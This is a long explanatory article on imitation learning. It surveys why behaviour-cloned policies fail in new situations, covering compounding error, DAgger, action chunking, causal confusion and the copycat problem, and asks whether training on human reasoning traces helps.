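# Imitating human behaviour without the thought behind it: brittleness in new situations, and training on human reasoning

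## Imitating behaviour, imitating thought, and the claim about brittleness

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine on examples of an expert doing a task. It suits tasks that people find easier to do than to specify, such as landing an aircraft or merging into traffic. The expert is usually a person, though Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, also count an existing control program as one. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions the expert took in them. Training on many demonstrations produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what a system observes to an action. The number of steps in a task is its horizon, written H. A ten-minute drive with ten steering decisions a second has a horizon of 6,000.

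Behaviour cloning is the plainest version. It uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation, and nothing else. For each recorded pair of a situation s and an action a, the policy π gives the expert's action some probability π(a|s), and training makes the average of the negative logarithms as small as it can:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The sum runs over all N recorded pairs. For each pair, a policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.01 adds 4.6. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the logarithm is used because lowering this average is the same as raising the likelihood of the expert's whole record under the policy. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, *Ratatouille* (2025), a study of robots moving among pedestrians, instead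 uses the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

The formula has no term for whether the car arrived or what the driver was trying to do, so the aim of the task is present only implicitly, in the actions. A situation that never occurs in the data adds nothing to the sum, so the loss doesn't directly constrain what the policy does there.

Such situations are out of distribution, meaning absent from the training data or very rare in it. This is a matter of degree, since no two camera frames are identical, so someone has to decide how different a situation must be to count. Driving researchers call unusual events the "long tail", and *SteerVLA* (2026) notes that driving data cover them poorly.

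### The same actions for different reasons

Suppose a driver is recorded taking the same street to work every weekday. A school with children outside it, a 30 km/h speed limit sign and a speed camera all stand within a few metres of each other halfway along the street. In every recording, she slows from 50 to 30 km/h just before them. She might be keeping to the posted limit, watching for children, or avoiding a fine. Suppose she then drives on two streets that the recordings do not cover.

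| Her reason for slowing | School street (recorded) | Children, limit 50, no camera | Limit 30, no children, no camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the posted limit | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Watches for children | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Avoids fines | 30 | 50 | 50 |

A policy that matches the recorded column perfectly has the same loss whichever row it later follows, and it may follow none of them. For example, it may have learned to brake when it sees the bakery awning across the road. That would be causal confusion, which means relying on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

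One remark from the driver about the children would settle the question, but so would footage of her on the two other streets. The example shows that a record of reasons is one way to supply the missing information, not that it is the only way.

No amount of footage of a person's behaviour is enough to determine their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a fully known policy cannot be split uniquely into a goal and a planning procedure, and that a preference for simple explanations does not pick out the right split. For example, a driver who wants to be on time and always chooses the best route for that goal drives identically to one who wants to be late and always chooses the worst route for that goal. This ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to copy the driving, but it matters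 to someone who wants to extract the goal and pursue it better than the demonstrator did.

### Where the claim comes from

Researchers have complained that clones break in new situations for almost as long as behavioural cloning has existed. Bain and Sammut (1995), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe a project in which three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator. A rule-learning program turned the log of about 90,000 events into decision trees that worked the controls. The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly, apparently because pruning the trees removed the pilots' slips. But such a clone "can fail entirely" outside the range of the training flights. Bain and Sammut attributed this to the absence of goals, arguing that a clone with no representation of how a control action achieves a goal cannot choose flexibly in a totally new situation.

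The version about *thought* took its present form in *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023), which hypothesised that artificial agents generalise and adapt poorly because they lack the benefits of thinking in language. The paper proposed training agents on the thoughts people have while acting as well as on their actions, and reported an advantage over behaviour cloning that grew as test tasks moved further from the training tasks. In July 2023, a TechTalks article, *How to teach AI to imitate human thought and action*, stated the hypothesis as fact: "Without backing actions with thought, AI systems can become brittle". It added that they can become prone to unpredictable mistakes in novel situations.

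Two later developments, chain of thought and vision-language-action models, carried the idea into larger systems. Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model generates before its answer or action. A vision-language-action model is a robot or driving policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) combines them in a driving system, and attributes the brittleness of imitation-trained driving in rare, dangerous situations to sparse supervision and limited causal understanding. These two causes call for different remedies. More footage of rare events would address the sparse supervision even if nobody recorded the driver's reasons.

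A thought trace is a written or symbolic record of the intermediate steps between observation and action. Thought-grounded training is any training that uses such traces as well as actions or answers. It may use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct previous thoughts during training instead of its own. It may also use reasoning dropout, which leaves the trace out of some examples so that the model can act without producing one.

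### What "the thought" may be

The thing said to be missing differs a good deal from author to author.

What is missing from a record of behaviour may be the operator's goal. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko (1997) notes that an operator's action depends on both the state of the machine and the current goal, but the log records the state and not the goal, which is in the operator's head. The same state can therefore appear in the data with different actions, and a cloning program has to treat the difference as noise. A program can learn goals without a verbal account from the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as the main alternative to cloning, uses demonstrations to infer a reward function, a numerical score that the expert's behaviour would maximise, and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. In *Goal-Directed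 Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut's program learned goal settings together with the control skill to reach them, and could then reuse the learnt manoeuvres on a flight path that included new manoeuvres.

The thought behind an action may be the search or planning that leads from the goal to the action. The traces in Hu and Clune's experiment are thought in this sense, although the experiment is described in terms of human thinking. A hand-coded solver produced the actions, and fixed rules translated its internal states into English phrases such as "open red door to explore". Apart from some noise added on purpose, the traces therefore record what generated the actions, which human narration is not guaranteed to do.

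Most people have in mind verbal reasoning, meaning what a person says or writes about the decision, but a result from the cloning literature suggests that people can't always put their skill into words. Bratko reports on students who learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, watching only four bars on a screen. Two who had succeeded then spent about a week in total trying to write down their skill as a program, but none of their programs could complete the task. Later one of them ran a learning program on recordings of his own control actions and got several controllers that worked. By then he knew what the bars stood for, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The students themselves suspected that some of their decisions were reflexes they were not aware of. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, says that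 most human skill is subconscious and becomes conscious only when something unfamiliar turns up. If so, commentary on routine driving will contain little reasoning, and the useful commentary will come from unfamiliar situations, which demonstrations rarely include.

Finally, models can be trained on brain activity. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a form of process supervision, which guides how a model computes as well as what it predicts. In *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, Kapitonova and Ball (2026) trained controllers to reach targets with a simulated arm while aligning their internal states with recordings from the motor cortex of three macaques. On directions absent from both the recordings and the controllers' training, this method did better overall than every alternative, including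 alignment to movement data and to recordings shuffled between reaches. But in three of the six pairings of monkey and network type, alignment to movement data gave a lower median error than alignment to brain activity.

Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, call the gains from brain data in earlier studies modest and note that some may come from generic regularisation, the steadying effect of almost any extra constraint on a model. In their own simplified mathematical model, fitting to brain data unrelated to the task still helps a little. Where brain data do carry real information, they help by indicating which features of the input the brain ignores and a learner can therefore disregard, such as the awning in the driving example.

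### Three claims in one sentence

"Actions copied without the thought behind them break in new situations, so copy the thought too" runs together three claims.

1. Cloned policies do worse in new situations.
2. They do worse because the thought is missing.
3. Supplying the thought repairs them.

The claim that clones do worse is the easiest to believe, but it still needs a comparison, because people also do worse in some conditions, such as driving in fog. A fair test measures how far each situation lies from the training data and reports, at each distance, the clone's success alongside that of the demonstrator or of a different learner given the same data. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) propose a measure of this sort, the "generalisation boundary", which is the greatest distance from the training contexts at which a policy's success rate still reaches a chosen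 threshold. It is easy to confuse novelty with difficulty in such tests. Hu and Clune counted a task as out of distribution when its solution was long or its instructions complex, roughly one standard deviation or more above the training average, so their unfamiliar tasks were also harder. The word "unpredictable" also implies that a person who knows the training data could not say in advance where the policy will fail, and testing that means asking someone to predict the failures.

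Recent authors disagree about the cause of this brittleness. Gavenski and colleagues call current imitation learners "sophisticated memorisation machines" and consider the failure foundational because the agents learn only associations between states and actions, never the structure of the task. Their paper is a research agenda and offers no experiment that isolates this cause. In the survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) advise engineers to check more ordinary causes first, including gaps in the data, the length of history the policy sees, training choices, and compounding error, in which small mistakes grow as each one leads the policy into situations the demonstrations did not cover. Another possible cause is a faulty cue. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a clone can predict the expert very well in its training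 domain and still be brittle once the measurements change, because it relies on correlations that need not persist.

To show that missing thought causes the failure, an experimenter would have to vary only the thought, holding the demonstrations, the model's size and the amount of training fixed. It would also help to test separately whether adding action-only demonstrations of situations missing from the original set fixes the failure. If it does, lack of coverage explains the failure at least as well. Where the errors occur is also evidence. If missing reasons are the cause, errors should be concentrated where plausible reasons lead to different actions, as on the two unrecorded streets, and rare where a scene looks new but every reason leads to the same action.

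The repair could work even if the diagnosis is wrong. A second brake pedal on the instructor's side prevents crashes, but learners don't crash for want of one. Equally, the diagnosis could be right and the repair fail, because the trace is a poor record of the thought or because the policy makes no use of it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) writes a reasoning policy as a product of two parts:

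π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)

The model first generates a trace z from an observation o, then an action a given both o and z. This equation doesn't require the action to depend on the trace, so a model can satisfy it by writing sensible reasons and then steering from the camera image alone.

A better score after training on traces therefore leaves the question open. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) suggests that counterfactual reasoning added to driving models may act as a linguistic shortcut, changing how often they choose each action without improving their grasp of causes. Answering the question requires a comparison model trained on the same demonstrations, but with the traces swapped between examples. If swapped traces help as much as the correct ones, the improvement doesn't come from their content. Experimenters should also rewrite the trained model's reasons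 and check whether its actions change. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested several driving models this way, inserting rationales for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the models had the camera view or the car's recent motion.

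## How small errors accumulate when only actions are copied

Compounding error was already a concern with one of the earliest driving networks. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes a three-layer network that turned camera and laser images of a road into a direction of travel. Pomerleau first trained it on simulated road scenes. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how he later replaced the simulations with a human driver, who drove a modified Chevrolet van at about 4 miles an hour for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the driver's steering from the current camera image. The network was tiny, with 960 inputs (one for each pixel), five hidden units, and 30 output units running from sharp left to sharp right.

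Pomerleau saw that plain behaviour cloning like this would not teach the network to recover from its own mistakes. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no view of the road from a metre too far left and no example of steering back from there. When the network eventually drifted off centre, it would receive an image unlike any it had trained on.

Pomerleau simulated the missing views with software that shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, and corrected the steering direction to match. In a companion paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he also rotated the images by up to six degrees. The resulting networks drove the van at up to 20 miles an hour, its top speed, including on parts of the road they had never encountered.

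Pomerleau calculated the steering directions for the altered images with a simple rule, rather than taking them straight from the driver. The right direction was the one that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. The remedy therefore relied on an engineer's assumption about the driver's aim, but not on any record of the driver's thoughts.

### Why the damage grows with the square of the horizon

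Suppose that a clone has to act for 100 steps. As long as it is still on the expert's path, it has a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step. A wrong action takes it off the path, where it has no training data, so assume the worst and count every later step as spoilt too. Step t is then good only if the first t actions were all correct, which has a probability of 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of spoilt steps is

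Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37, summed from t = 1 to 100

If the clone instead returned to the path immediately after each mistake, the expected number would be 100 × 0.01 = 1. Both clones would score 99% on held-out demonstrations, because these only test them on the expert's path.

The effect of task length is easier to see with a smaller error rate. At 0.1% per step and with no recovery, a 50-step task has about 1.25 spoilt steps on average, and a 100-step task has about 4.9. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of spoilt steps, because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps left to spoil after it.

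Ross and Bagnell gave the general version in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of running a policy π, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let π* be the expert. If the clone errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, then

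J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε

This is because the chance of at least one mistake in H steps is at most Hε, and a mistake can add at most H to the total loss.

The bound is tight, in the sense that there are problems where the extra cost really does grow this way. Ross and Bagnell constructed one. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it always reads the correct previous item, which is teacher forcing, but at test time it reads its own output. By the formula they quote, an error rate of 1% can lead to about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100. (Generated reasoning has the same structure, so errors can compound inside a chain of thought as well.)

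The worst-case bound is tight, but errors may accumulate more slowly in practice. On a wide, straight road, a van that drifts a little still gets roughly the same input as in training, and many of its mistakes will have almost no effect.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

If the trouble is that the expert never visits the places where the learner goes wrong, one can take the expert there. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

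1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself.
3. For every state that the learner reached, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
4. The new pairs of states and actions join the old ones, and the learner retrains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, after which the engineer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

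In the early rounds, the expert may also take some of the actions in step 2, because a poor first learner would otherwise spend much of its time in states that no later learner will reach.

How much this helps depends on how bad a single mistake is. The recoverability parameter μ (Ross and colleagues write u) is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In an empty car park, an expert can undo a wrong turn of the wheel within a step or two, so μ is small. On a mountain road without a barrier, μ can be as large as H. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH, at least one of the learner's policies satisfies

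J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μHε + a constant

With μ = 1, ε = 1% and H = 100, the middle term is 1, as in the case of immediate recovery above. With μ = H, it goes back to H²ε, because DAgger can't help with mistakes that even the expert couldn't correct.

The two bounds also use ε for different things. In the bound for cloning, it is the error on the expert's states. In the bound for DAgger, it is the error of the best available policy on the states that the learners reached, including skids and near misses, and this may be harder to keep small. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to steer a car in a 3D racing game, with a human expert, and to play Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods on both, but it requires an expert to be available throughout training.

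### When the quadratic penalty disappears

For years the usual account was that cloning suffers from quadratic compounding and DAgger avoids it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic penalty is not an inherent cost of learning from recordings. Their result needs three conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, as in the formula for behaviour cloning given earlier.
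- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern networks do.
- The policy class, meaning the set Π of all policies that the learner could end up with, contains the expert.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the clone π̂ then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is expected reward instead of cost, R is the most reward a whole run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and n is the number of demonstrations. H does not appear in the formula. If a run is rewarded only at the end, based on whether it succeeded, a longer task does not increase the clone's penalty. If a run can earn reward at every step, R grows with H, and the penalty grows linearly with H.

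The new result concerns how small the error becomes after n demonstrations, so it is consistent with the worked example, where a clone that errs on 1% of steps and never recovers still spoils 37 steps out of 100. The older analysis bounded the average error per step, then multiplied by H to get the chance of a mistake anywhere in a run. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. The clone and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. An error measured on the expert's runs therefore carries over to the clone's own runs without amplification. They also prove that under these conditions no method that queries the expert, including DAgger, can do better across all policy classes.

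They tested the prediction by varying the length of four tasks. For each task, they recorded a neural network acting as the expert and trained a fresh network with the same architecture to copy it, which guaranteed the third condition. They also scaled the rewards so that the possible total stayed the same as the task got longer.

| Task | What the clone has to do | Effect of a longer horizon on its shortfall |
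|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Make a simulated figure walk | Almost none |
| BeamRider | Play an Atari shooting game | Slight decrease |
| Car | Avoid obstacles on a grid and reach a goal | Slight increase |
| Dyck | Close a string of brackets in the right order | Increase |

In Walker2d and BeamRider, the horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps. One likely reason for the flat or falling curves is that longer demonstrations provide more data. A 500-step demonstration contains ten times as many examples as a 50-step one, and with shared parameters they all train the same network. The bracket task gave different results because longer strings need a more complex expert. By a rough measure based on the size of its weights, the expert network became more complex as the strings grew.

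The third condition is the main concern with human demonstrators. People act on memory and on things the camera misses, so a network that takes a single frame as input can't represent what they do. Foster and colleagues show that when the policy class does not contain the expert, a term that grows with H can return, depending on how the mismatch is measured. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found the same thing in experiments on tasks where the learner observes only part of the state. The clone's error grew strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's grew less. The paper suggests that mismatch between the expert and the policy class may be a more fundamental cause of this growth than a shortage of data.

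Another exception arises when the expert's choices are partly random. The number of demonstrations needed can then grow with H² in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert during training. DAgger also keeps its advantage when each time step has its own policy, and when an action is hard to copy but its consequences are easy to correct. Foster and colleagues illustrate the second case with a two-step task that they admit is somewhat contrived.

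### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The results so far count any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. This works for chess moves, but if the expert steers at 3 degrees and the clone at 3.001, that also counts as a mistake, and the clone will make one at practically every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner can get within about 1/n of a smooth function from n examples and still never match it exactly. The guarantees from Ross and Bagnell and from Foster and colleagues are therefore of little use in most of robotics.

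Small copying errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in control problems that look harmless. Simchowitz and colleagues construct such problems, in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system settles down by itself after a nudge. On some of these problems, a smooth, deterministic clone can have a small error ε on the expert's data and still have an error in use of at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ · ε, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

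In a simplified version, let x be the distance from the expert's path. At each step, the system multiplies x by either +ρ or −ρ, with ρ a little over 1, and then adds the control input u. The sign is fixed and the expert knows it, but the expert is always at x = 0, so the sign can't be learned from the recordings. Close to the path, any smooth clone responds roughly as u = kx for some number k. Each step then multiplies x by k + ρ if the sign is positive and by k − ρ if it is negative, and no choice of k makes both of these smaller than 1 in size. With ρ = 1.05, for example, k = −1.05 cancels the error if the sign is positive but more than doubles it at every step if the sign is negative.

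In the construction behind the main theorem, doing nothing would be safe, but it would not copy the expert. The simulations support this, since random control inputs ended with less error than any of the learned policies. The clone's error in use also rose during training, even though its validation loss fell.

The theorem applies to every method that learns only from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment, and even to a learner that knows the cost function. So in these problems, knowing exactly what the expert wanted would not be enough, because the learner still wouldn't know how the system responds away from the expert's path. If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the error can grow like 2ᴴ no matter what kind of policy the learner produces, provided the state has enough dimensions.

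Better data can prevent this. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert steadies the system and the recorded states are well spread, the error of plain cloning in use exceeds its training error by a factor that grows only in proportion to H, apart from a small term for states at the edge of the data. "Well spread" means roughly that the states scatter in every direction around the path instead of lying along a thin line. Adding random noise to the expert's controls can produce this spread. Pomerleau's shifted images had much the same effect.

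Two papers examine how ordinary engineering choices contribute to accumulating errors. Many robot policies convert continuous actions into tokens so that a language model can generate them. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), dividing the range of actions into bins adds a comparable amount of error in use and on the expert's data. Some learned encodings fit the expert's data well but do much worse in use because they are not smooth. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses the low-level controller that moves a robot's joints towards the positions the policy requests. A stiff, lightly damped controller amplifies the policy's errors most, and a compliant, heavily damped one amplifies them least. Comparing controller settings by validation loss alone can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

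### Action chunking and the expert's hidden state

In the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, errors did not grow exponentially when the clones used action chunking. A chunking policy predicts several actions at once and carries out some or all of them before taking its next observation. Nearly every large robot policy now works this way, and the standard explanation for why chunking helps has been that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound.

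Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested that explanation with a delayed policy, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, an ordinary single-step policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, the best chunking policy 89.2%, and the best delayed policy 94.0%. The delayed policy makes as many decisions as the single-step one, so the gain here can't come from making fewer decisions.

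Surprisingly, a policy can do better with older observations. Lazzati and colleagues explain that these date from before the policy's latest errors, and so look more like the training data. They prove that, when the system responds smoothly, a single-step policy's error can grow like 2ᴴ over H steps, whereas acting in chunks of k steps, or on observations delayed by k steps, limits the growth to (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and k = 10, this lowers the worst case from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁰, which is still far too large to be a useful guarantee.

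Chunking also helped with pauses in the demonstrations. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators tended to stop at the handle before pulling. Nothing visible changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the present has no information about how long it has been waiting. It learns to either wait or move with some probability, which differs from what the demonstrators did. Neither benefit fully explains the improvement from chunking. On Tool Hang, a hard assembly task, the single-step policy succeeded 28.0% of the time, the delayed one 51.6% and the chunking one 75.2%. Picking a different delay at random at each step raised success to 71.8%, which suggests that chunking also works a little like averaging over several predictors.

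Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, think the expert's hidden state matters more than compounding error. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, they scripted an expert that acted only on what the policy could see. Policies trained on its demonstrations did best when they looked again at every step. When the researchers gave the expert hidden habits, such as pauses of a secretly chosen length, it became useful again for policies to carry out long chunks of actions without looking. Compounding error had a clear effect with only 100 demonstrations, but from 200 upwards, adding more did little to change which chunk length worked best.

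They also tried a form of DAgger in which a person marks where a failed run went wrong and the expert takes over from there. Three rounds of 40 corrections fixed missed insertions but did not stop the robot from repeatedly lining up the table leg without picking it up, presumably because the corrections contained the same hidden habits. A longer memory helped. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that received the last 12 to 20 frames and took a new observation after fewer than four steps reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with two frames.

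The two teams don't fully agree. Across the Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a demonstrator relied on the past and how much chunking helped, and they report that policies with a long memory usually perform very poorly. The small amount of data may explain much of this. Each task had fifty demonstrations, well below the level at which Zeng and colleagues saw compounding error fade, and a policy with a longer memory needs more examples to learn from.

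*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) gives a reason not to rely too heavily on chunking. It measures what happens to an error in a chunking system, both when the robot finishes the chunk and when it replans, and finds few states where the error can confidently be said to die away. The paper recommends training recovery explicitly, by exposing the policy to deviations, instead of expecting it to emerge from standard imitation.

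### Remedies without thoughts, and roads without demonstrations

Shifted images, expert corrections, noisier demonstrations, action chunks, delays and longer memory all reduce this kind of failure, and none of them needs a record of the demonstrator's thoughts. Recording those thoughts during ordinary demonstrations would not automatically supply the missing examples of recovery. A driver who never leaves the middle of the road has no occasion to say "I'm too far left, so I'll steer right", so her commentary lacks the same corrections as her steering.

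The strongest reason to record thought here is that the expert's actions depend on hidden state. A note such as "second attempt at lining up the leg" would directly give a policy what Zeng and colleagues had it infer from a dozen frames. They did something similar in their simulated kitchen, where they gave the policy the order of the subtasks so that the expert's plan was not hidden from it. Whether such notes work better than a longer memory on the same demonstrations would need testing, and probably depends on how much of the hidden state can be inferred from recent frames.

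All the theorems above also assume that the clone is tested in the environment where the demonstrations took place, with the same starting situations and the same physics. The clone reaches unfamiliar states only through its own mistakes. People who call cloned policies brittle often mean that they fail in new environments, such as a street that nobody recorded. With DAgger, the clone would be put at odd positions on the street outside the school, and the driver who slows down there would say what to do in each. The clone could learn to follow that street flawlessly and still have no basis for deciding whether to slow down for children on a street where the limit is 50.

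*Learning When to Stop* (2026) treats a change in how the environment behaves as a separate problem. Its framework gives the learner a rule for when to stop partway through a task, so that it does not have to keep acting where the demonstrations no longer apply.

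## How a copied policy comes to depend on the wrong cue

A copied driving policy can fail on a new street without first drifting off course. If it has learned to brake when it sees the bakery awning, it won't brake on a school street without a bakery. The standard account of such failures is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), which begins with a hypothetical example of two driving networks.

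Two networks are trained to imitate a driver from recordings. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only B can drive. When the light is on in the recordings, the driver is nearly always braking, so A learns to brake when the light is on, even though braking is what turns the light on. Once A is in control, the light stays off until A brakes, so A never starts braking.

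Held-out recordings don't reveal the fault, because the light accompanies braking there too. An image classifier can still perform well using such a cue, as long as its test images come from the same source as its training images. But a policy's own actions help determine what it observes next, so relying on the cue causes errors once the policy is in control.

### More input, worse control

To reproduce the fault from the brake light example, De Haan and colleagues showed policies their previous action in MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. In the Atari games, they drew a symbol for the previous action on the screen. The comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations but no information about the previous action.

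All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the comparison policies approached the expert's reward. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, seeing the previous action improved held-out prediction but lowered the score.

The paper also reproduces results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent path. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

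| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Statistics on the recordings alone will not reliably identify the irrelevant input. In MountainCar, the two true causes of the expert's action shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with it, and the irrelevant input shared 0.65. A common method of causal discovery tests whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs scored below 0.03 bits on this test, which would mean that none of them causes the expert's action. The test fails because the current state in MountainCar follows exactly from the previous state and action, so it adds no information once those are known.

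De Haan and colleagues therefore look for the true causes by experiment:

1. They describe each observation by n separate features and train one network with a random subset of them hidden each time. The network also receives a list of which features are visible, so it holds a policy for every one of the 2ⁿ subsets.
2. They try out some of these policies. Either each policy performs the task and they record its total reward, or an expert supplies the right action in states where the policies disagree most.
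3. They fit a linear score that estimates how much each feature helps, and keep the features that do.

The score is linear because Pong needed 30 features, which have over a billion subsets, too many to test one by one. On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified the correct causes within tens of attempts. DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach a similar reward.

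The fix has two weaknesses. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. Only running the policies helped there, and that requires a reward signal, which ordinary demonstrations lack. The features also have to be separable. Replacing MountainCar's three inputs with mixtures of them lowered the score with expert queries from −140 to −165.

### Repeating the last action

The most common wrong cue in practice is probably the policy's own last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. For example, a recording might show a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action would match the driver in every frame except the one where the light changes, but it would never set off if it were driving.

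A network can take this shortcut whenever its inputs reveal the previous action, and two consecutive frames are often enough. To detect the shortcut, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. On all six simulated robots tested, the clone's actions were easier to predict than those of the expert it had copied. The prediction error for the clone was about a third of the error for the expert on a running robot called HalfCheetah, and about a fortieth on a humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

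Removing the history doesn't always help. The six robots had no direct reading of their velocities, and on five of them a clone that saw two frames still did better than a clone that saw one. Wen and colleagues instead train a second network, an adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that make the adversary fail. The adversary also receives the correct current action, so the policy isn't penalised for keeping information that the two actions share.

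This, combined with a limit on how much information passes through the features, raised the reward on all six robots. On Walker2d, a pair of simulated legs, the reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. On Hopper, the adversary alone more than doubled the reward, even though the policy's error in predicting the expert's held-out actions grew about tenfold. Choosing between these two policies by held-out error would therefore have meant picking the worse one. The method brought no significant improvement when the inputs were images, which is a serious limit for driving.

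Driving systems show the same fault when they stop and don't start again. Codevilla, López and colleagues call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Their policy receives a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary from one moment to the next, so the policy learns to treat low speed as a cue for not accelerating.

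More data of the same kind made this worse. Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving, and the share of test drives that ended with the car motionless rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, the policy trained on 10 hours performed best. Their explanation is that most of the extra data is routine driving, so it strengthens the accidental correlation faster than it adds the rare events that would break it.

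As a partial fix, they made the network predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes the network to use visible evidence such as free road or a green light. In a new town with new weather, this raised the share of successful drives from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested whether enough varied data would make the problem go away. They used scripted robot demonstrations designed to resemble human ones, with smooth movements, varied speeds and grasps, and occasional mistakes. A computer generated these so fast that a policy could train on a continuous stream of new ones. Giving the policy the previous 24 steps lowered its prediction error but made it worse at the task. The policy may have been copying its last action,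 or the longer input may have given it more ways to meet something unfamiliar. Park and Levine don't settle which explanation is right. Their result is also in tension with the furniture-assembly study by Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, where a longer memory helped once there were 1,000 demonstrations, so it isn't yet clear when memory helps a cloned policy.

### When the expert knows something the imitator can't see

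The right cue can also be missing from the input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a record from the items before it, trains on the expert's choices and their results, without the prize's location as an input.

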